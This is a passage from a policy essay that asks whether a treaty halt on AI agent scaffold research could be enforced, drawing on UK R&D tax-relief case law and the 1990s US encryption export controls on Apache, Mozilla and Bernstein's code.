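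The company argued that its automated analysis was new and more detailed than manual checks or existing products. The government's guidelines allow such a claim even when the components are standard. Combining them involves uncertainty if a competent professional can't readily deduce how to make them work together, but assembling them to an established pattern involves little or none. In July 2024 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals, decided on the balance of probabilities that the project met the guidelines, and allowed the claim. RPG Crouch Chapman, an accountancy firm, concludes that using open-source tools doesn't disqualify a project that goes substantially beyond routine development. The decision does not bind other tribunals, as Haslehurst stresses in *Get Onbord Ltd*.

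The MIRI draft would probably produce nearly the opposite result. A tribunal classed Get Onbord's work as research, but the company built its product for one business purpose, so the draft's exemption for specific applications would probably cover it. The appeal number in RandDTax's *GOL’s R&D Tax Credit Claim vs HMRC’s Claim Denial* (2024) is from 2022, so the tribunal took at least eighteen months to settle one project, while the developers of an agent framework may publish changes every day.

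### The editing tool and the summariser

The UK test starts with a baseline, which is well documented for the framework company's new file-editing tool. Agentless already used search-and-replace edits in 2024, and SWE-agent returned an error when an edit failed. A competent professional could readily combine the two ideas, so the tool is routine work, even if it is new to the company and helps its customers' agents finish many more jobs.

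The answer might have been different in early 2024, because someone designing an editing tool then faced an uncertainty that published work had not resolved. Yang and colleagues had to test many versions of SWE-agent to find out which features helped.

Under the American test, the tool might qualify even now if the company didn't know which design would work and systematically compared several. It would not qualify if the company just copied another product, because the credit excludes duplication.

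The summariser has a better claim in Britain, depending on how the company builds it. Asking a model to summarise its own history is an established method. But the company may want to keep the user's first instructions through hundreds of tool calls, and may find that published methods sometimes lose them, as Anthropic's own software can. It could then state a baseline (existing summarisers), a gap (lost instructions) and an uncertainty (whether any selection rule keeps the instructions without filling up the input).

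If HMRC accepted this, the relief would cover only part of the project. Experiments with different selection rules would count, as would tests whose results feed back into the design. The screen that displays the summary, the release to customers and tests that only confirm the finished product works would not. The experiments would still count as research even if none of the rules worked.

For a halt, a novelty criterion would have one clear advantage over the effect test. Its baseline is public knowledge, so companies could keep using every technique that existed when the agreement started, and a regulator would not have to treat a well-known editing tool as a new advance just because one company's framework lacked it. Companies also wouldn't need to run a benchmark to find out whether their work was restricted.

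But the baseline changes when someone publishes a technique, because copying it then becomes routine. Under a ban, one illegal publication would therefore make the technique legal for everyone else. Because trade secrets don't count toward the baseline, a small company that worked out for itself what Anthropic's or OpenAI's private scaffolds already do would be doing research, while the large developer could keep using its version. A ban could fix the baseline on a certain date, but inspectors would then need a record of what every competent professional knew on that date.

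### Why claimants cooperate

Tax relief works with such a vague line largely because claimants want to be on the research side of it. Companies identify their own projects and explain why they qualify. HMRC expects them to be able to state the intended advance and show how the project seeks it. According to ICAEW, an accountants' professional body, every claim since August 2023 has needed an additional information form, which the company must submit before its tax return. HMRC has computer specialists who advise its caseworkers, but it never has to search for research in companies that make no claim.

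The claimant also has to supply the evidence, and HMRC can refuse the relief if a company's records are poor. The OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft supplement to the manual, points out that without planning and budgeting it is hard to tell whether software work was novel or uncertain. It encourages companies to keep records that separate research from other development. ACCA's *Research and Development tax relief update* describes a free pilot scheme that gives smaller British companies guidance on the difficult parts of a claim before they make it.

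Even under these conditions, the line is expensive to police. HMRC estimated error and fraud in the relief at 17.6 per cent, or £1.34 billion, according to Kingsley Napley's *Get Onbord Limited* (2024). Claimants have a reason to exaggerate, so much of this presumably comes from companies that described ordinary development as research.

A ban would give them a reason to do the opposite. The framework company would describe its summariser as maintenance, and its engineers would testify that any competent professional could have written it. It would have no reason to record the uncertainty it faced or the designs it rejected. HMRC's distinction between kinds of testing would be especially easy to abuse because it depends on the test's purpose. OpenHands' developers use the same benchmark runs to find faults and measure improvement, and under a ban they could truthfully say that every run was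 a check for faults.

The OECD draft reports that Amazon declined to identify R&D separately in its reports to the US financial regulator. Amazon argued that it researches, develops and maintains its products simultaneously, so any division would be "imprecise and inconsistent" with how it innovates. Yet its published accounts include unclaimed R&D tax credits, which presumably required someone to work out which costs qualified. A company that resists separating research from maintenance in its financial reports would resist much harder if it faced criminal penalties.

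The burden of proof would probably move to the prosecution too. In a British or American criminal case, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a change was an advance a professional could not readily have deduced. Get Onbord and HMRC disagreed about this question even though both had the project's evidence. In a prosecution, an honest disagreement between experts would usually favour the defendant.

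Governments could keep the burden of proof on companies by requiring them to register scaffold projects and show that each one is routine. That might work for a few large laboratories, which would need permission for other work anyway. It would be much harder for hundreds of volunteers on an open-source framework, who have no tax return, project budget or compliance staff.

### Software with a place for encryption

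Until the end of 1996, the United States controlled encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on the technical questions. The munitions list also covered components specially designed for encryption software. Officials may have relied on this wording when they applied the rules to software that could merely accept encryption.

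The best-documented case involves Apache, then the most widely used web server (a program that sends web pages to users). Brian Behlendorf, a co-founder of the project, described the case in a statement he wrote in the mid-1990s for a lawsuit against the export rules, *Declaration of Brian Behlendorf* (2016, the date of the online copy). Apache was based on a server from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), an American research centre. In May 1995 an NCSA developer told the Apache programmers that, according to the NSA, the NCSA server violated the export rules.

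Neither server contained any encryption. The problem was a set of hooks, which are places in a program where other programmers can easily attach new code. These hooks let users add separately available libraries for Privacy Enhanced Mail, an encryption standard. Behlendorf compares them to the pockets in law books that hold later additions.

The Apache programmers removed the hooks. They lived in Australia, Poland, Britain and the United States, among other places, and Behlendorf says they could not feasibly maintain separate American and foreign versions. They also withdrew every version of Apache before 0.6.5 from their site. According to Apache's notice, NCSA advised them to remove the hooks but did not order them to, while Behlendorf writes that they had to change the code or risk criminal prosecution.

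Behlendorf complained more broadly that nearly all communication software could be modified to add encryption. If the rules covered any program with a place to attach it, he was afraid to write a great deal of ordinary software. In *Re: NSA and the NCSA/Apache web servers* (1995), an exchange on a cryptography mailing list, one person recalls asking the cryptographer Matt Blaze to publish his file-encryption program with the encryption removed. Blaze refused because lawyers at his employer, AT&T, believed the rules covered that version too. Another person replies that hooks could be exported with a licence, and that he had obtained one for a general-purpose hook. So the rules were not a complete ban, but licensing was much easier for a company with lawyers than for a group of volunteers.

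Browser developers had the same problem. When Netscape released the source code of its browser in 1998 as the Mozilla project, it removed the encryption modules and the code that called them. Programmers in Australia soon produced a version with strong encryption added back. Developers in Europe maintained encryption add-ons for Apache. The controls made American projects less useful and harder to maintain, but did not stop foreign users from getting secure servers and browsers.

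### Bernstein and the code that anyone could publish

Behlendorf's statement supported Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a mathematics student at Berkeley. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it, and in 1995 he sued. In *Bernstein v. United States*, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, because programmers use it to express ideas to one another as mathematicians use equations. She then found that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that people needed the government's permission before they could speak. The government transferred most encryption controls to the Commerce Department at the end of 1996, and she reached the same conclusion about the new rules in 1997.

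A panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed in 1999 by two votes to one. It objected mainly to the procedure, which gave officials almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, with no firm deadline and no adequate court review. It also stressed that its ruling was narrow and that much software is not expressive. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a way to control a computer.

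The ruling never became a binding precedent because the court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. Another appeals court held in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code. But in 2001 a third court accepted that code is speech and still upheld an order against a website that had published a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

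These cases matter for any American rule on scaffolds, since the source code of most frameworks is public. The MIRI draft would forbid states to publish or host prohibited research, and it gives officials wide power to change what is prohibited. That combination resembles the licensing system that the 1999 panel rejected. A treaty would not remove the difficulty, because American courts don't let treaties override the Constitution. A rule would have a better chance if it applied to what a scaffold does when someone runs it, with published criteria and quick access to a court.

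The January 2000 rules let people publish encryption source code online without prior review, as long as they sent the government a copy or a link. In October the government loosened the rules further, removing a 30-day waiting period for exports to the European Union and eight other countries and changing the treatment of open cryptographic interfaces and source code (Federal Register, 2000). Mozilla could then plan to include a complete open-source encryption library, partly because an important patent had entered the public domain. Apache included encryption in its main version from 2002.

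Publishing encryption code does not exempt every product that uses it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the rules, explains that a product doesn't count as publicly available merely because it contains or calls open-source encryption. BIS treats the product as a new item and evaluates it as a whole. Under a comparable rule for AI, people could publish a framework freely, but regulators would still examine a commercial agent built on it.

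### What an open interface means today

The current rules still restrict some plug-in points. BIS's *Part 772*, the glossary of the export regulations, defines an open cryptographic interface as a mechanism that lets a customer or anyone else insert encryption without the manufacturer's help. An interface is not open if it supports only a fixed set of algorithms and key lengths, or if the manufacturer has to approve each addition, for example by digitally signing it. In the 1990s, Windows loaded only encryption modules that Microsoft had signed.

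The definition also excludes general programming interfaces, which accept both encryption and other components and have no encryption functions of their own. Behlendorf's worry about all communication software would therefore be much less justified today. The hooks in the 1995 Apache code would probably still count, because their purpose was to attach encryption libraries, but a general system for adding modules to a web server would not.

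Tool-calling code resembles these interfaces because it matters for what it connects. The loop in an agent framework contains no model, just as Apache contained no encryption. The definition could also be used to divide a framework into general and open interfaces. The Model Context Protocol accepts any kind of tool, so it looks like a general interface. LiteLLM, which passes requests to model providers, looks more like an open interface, because it is built to connect models and lets users choose one without the framework developer's help.

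During a halt, a government could use the distinction between open and closed interfaces to allow scaffolds that run only approved models and restrict those that accept any model. Inspectors could check this without judging whether a scaffold was an advance. However, users of an open-source scaffold could delete the code that limits it to approved models. Microsoft made this kind of change harder by not publishing Windows' source code.

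The comparison does not hold for quality, because a better scaffold improves an agent's results, whereas a better hook does not make a cipher stronger. SWE-agent's interface, for example, outperformed an ordinary command line. A hook either lets the user attach strong encryption or doesn't, and officials can judge the cipher separately, for instance by its key length. Export officials therefore only had to find out whether an interface existed, but an agency that regulated scaffold research would have to compare one interface with another.

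The encryption comparison also fails because a government could control many leading AI models more easily than encryption libraries. An encryption library is a small program that runs on any computer, and a competent programmer could write one from a published paper. By 1995 such libraries were available around the world, so one of the few options left was to control the places where they plugged into other software. Few organisations can train a leading AI model, and many of the best models run only on their developers' servers. A provider can refuse a request, limit the tools a customer may use or withdraw a model, whichever scaffold the customer has written. Controlling these models directly would be easier than controlling the software around them.

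Open-weight models are closer to the encryption libraries of 1995, since nobody can recall the copies. Small models run on a laptop, but the largest need expensive hardware. A government that monitors large clusters would therefore have some control over the use of those largest models, though not over the scaffold.

The foreign add-ons for Apache and Mozilla are weaker evidence against a worldwide halt than they seem. American export rules failed partly because programmers in Australia and Europe could legally write the missing parts. An agreement binding those countries to the same rules would have made that work illegal. It would still have been hard to enforce, because writing an add-on took only a few skilled people and ordinary computers. A new scaffold takes little more than that plus access to a model.
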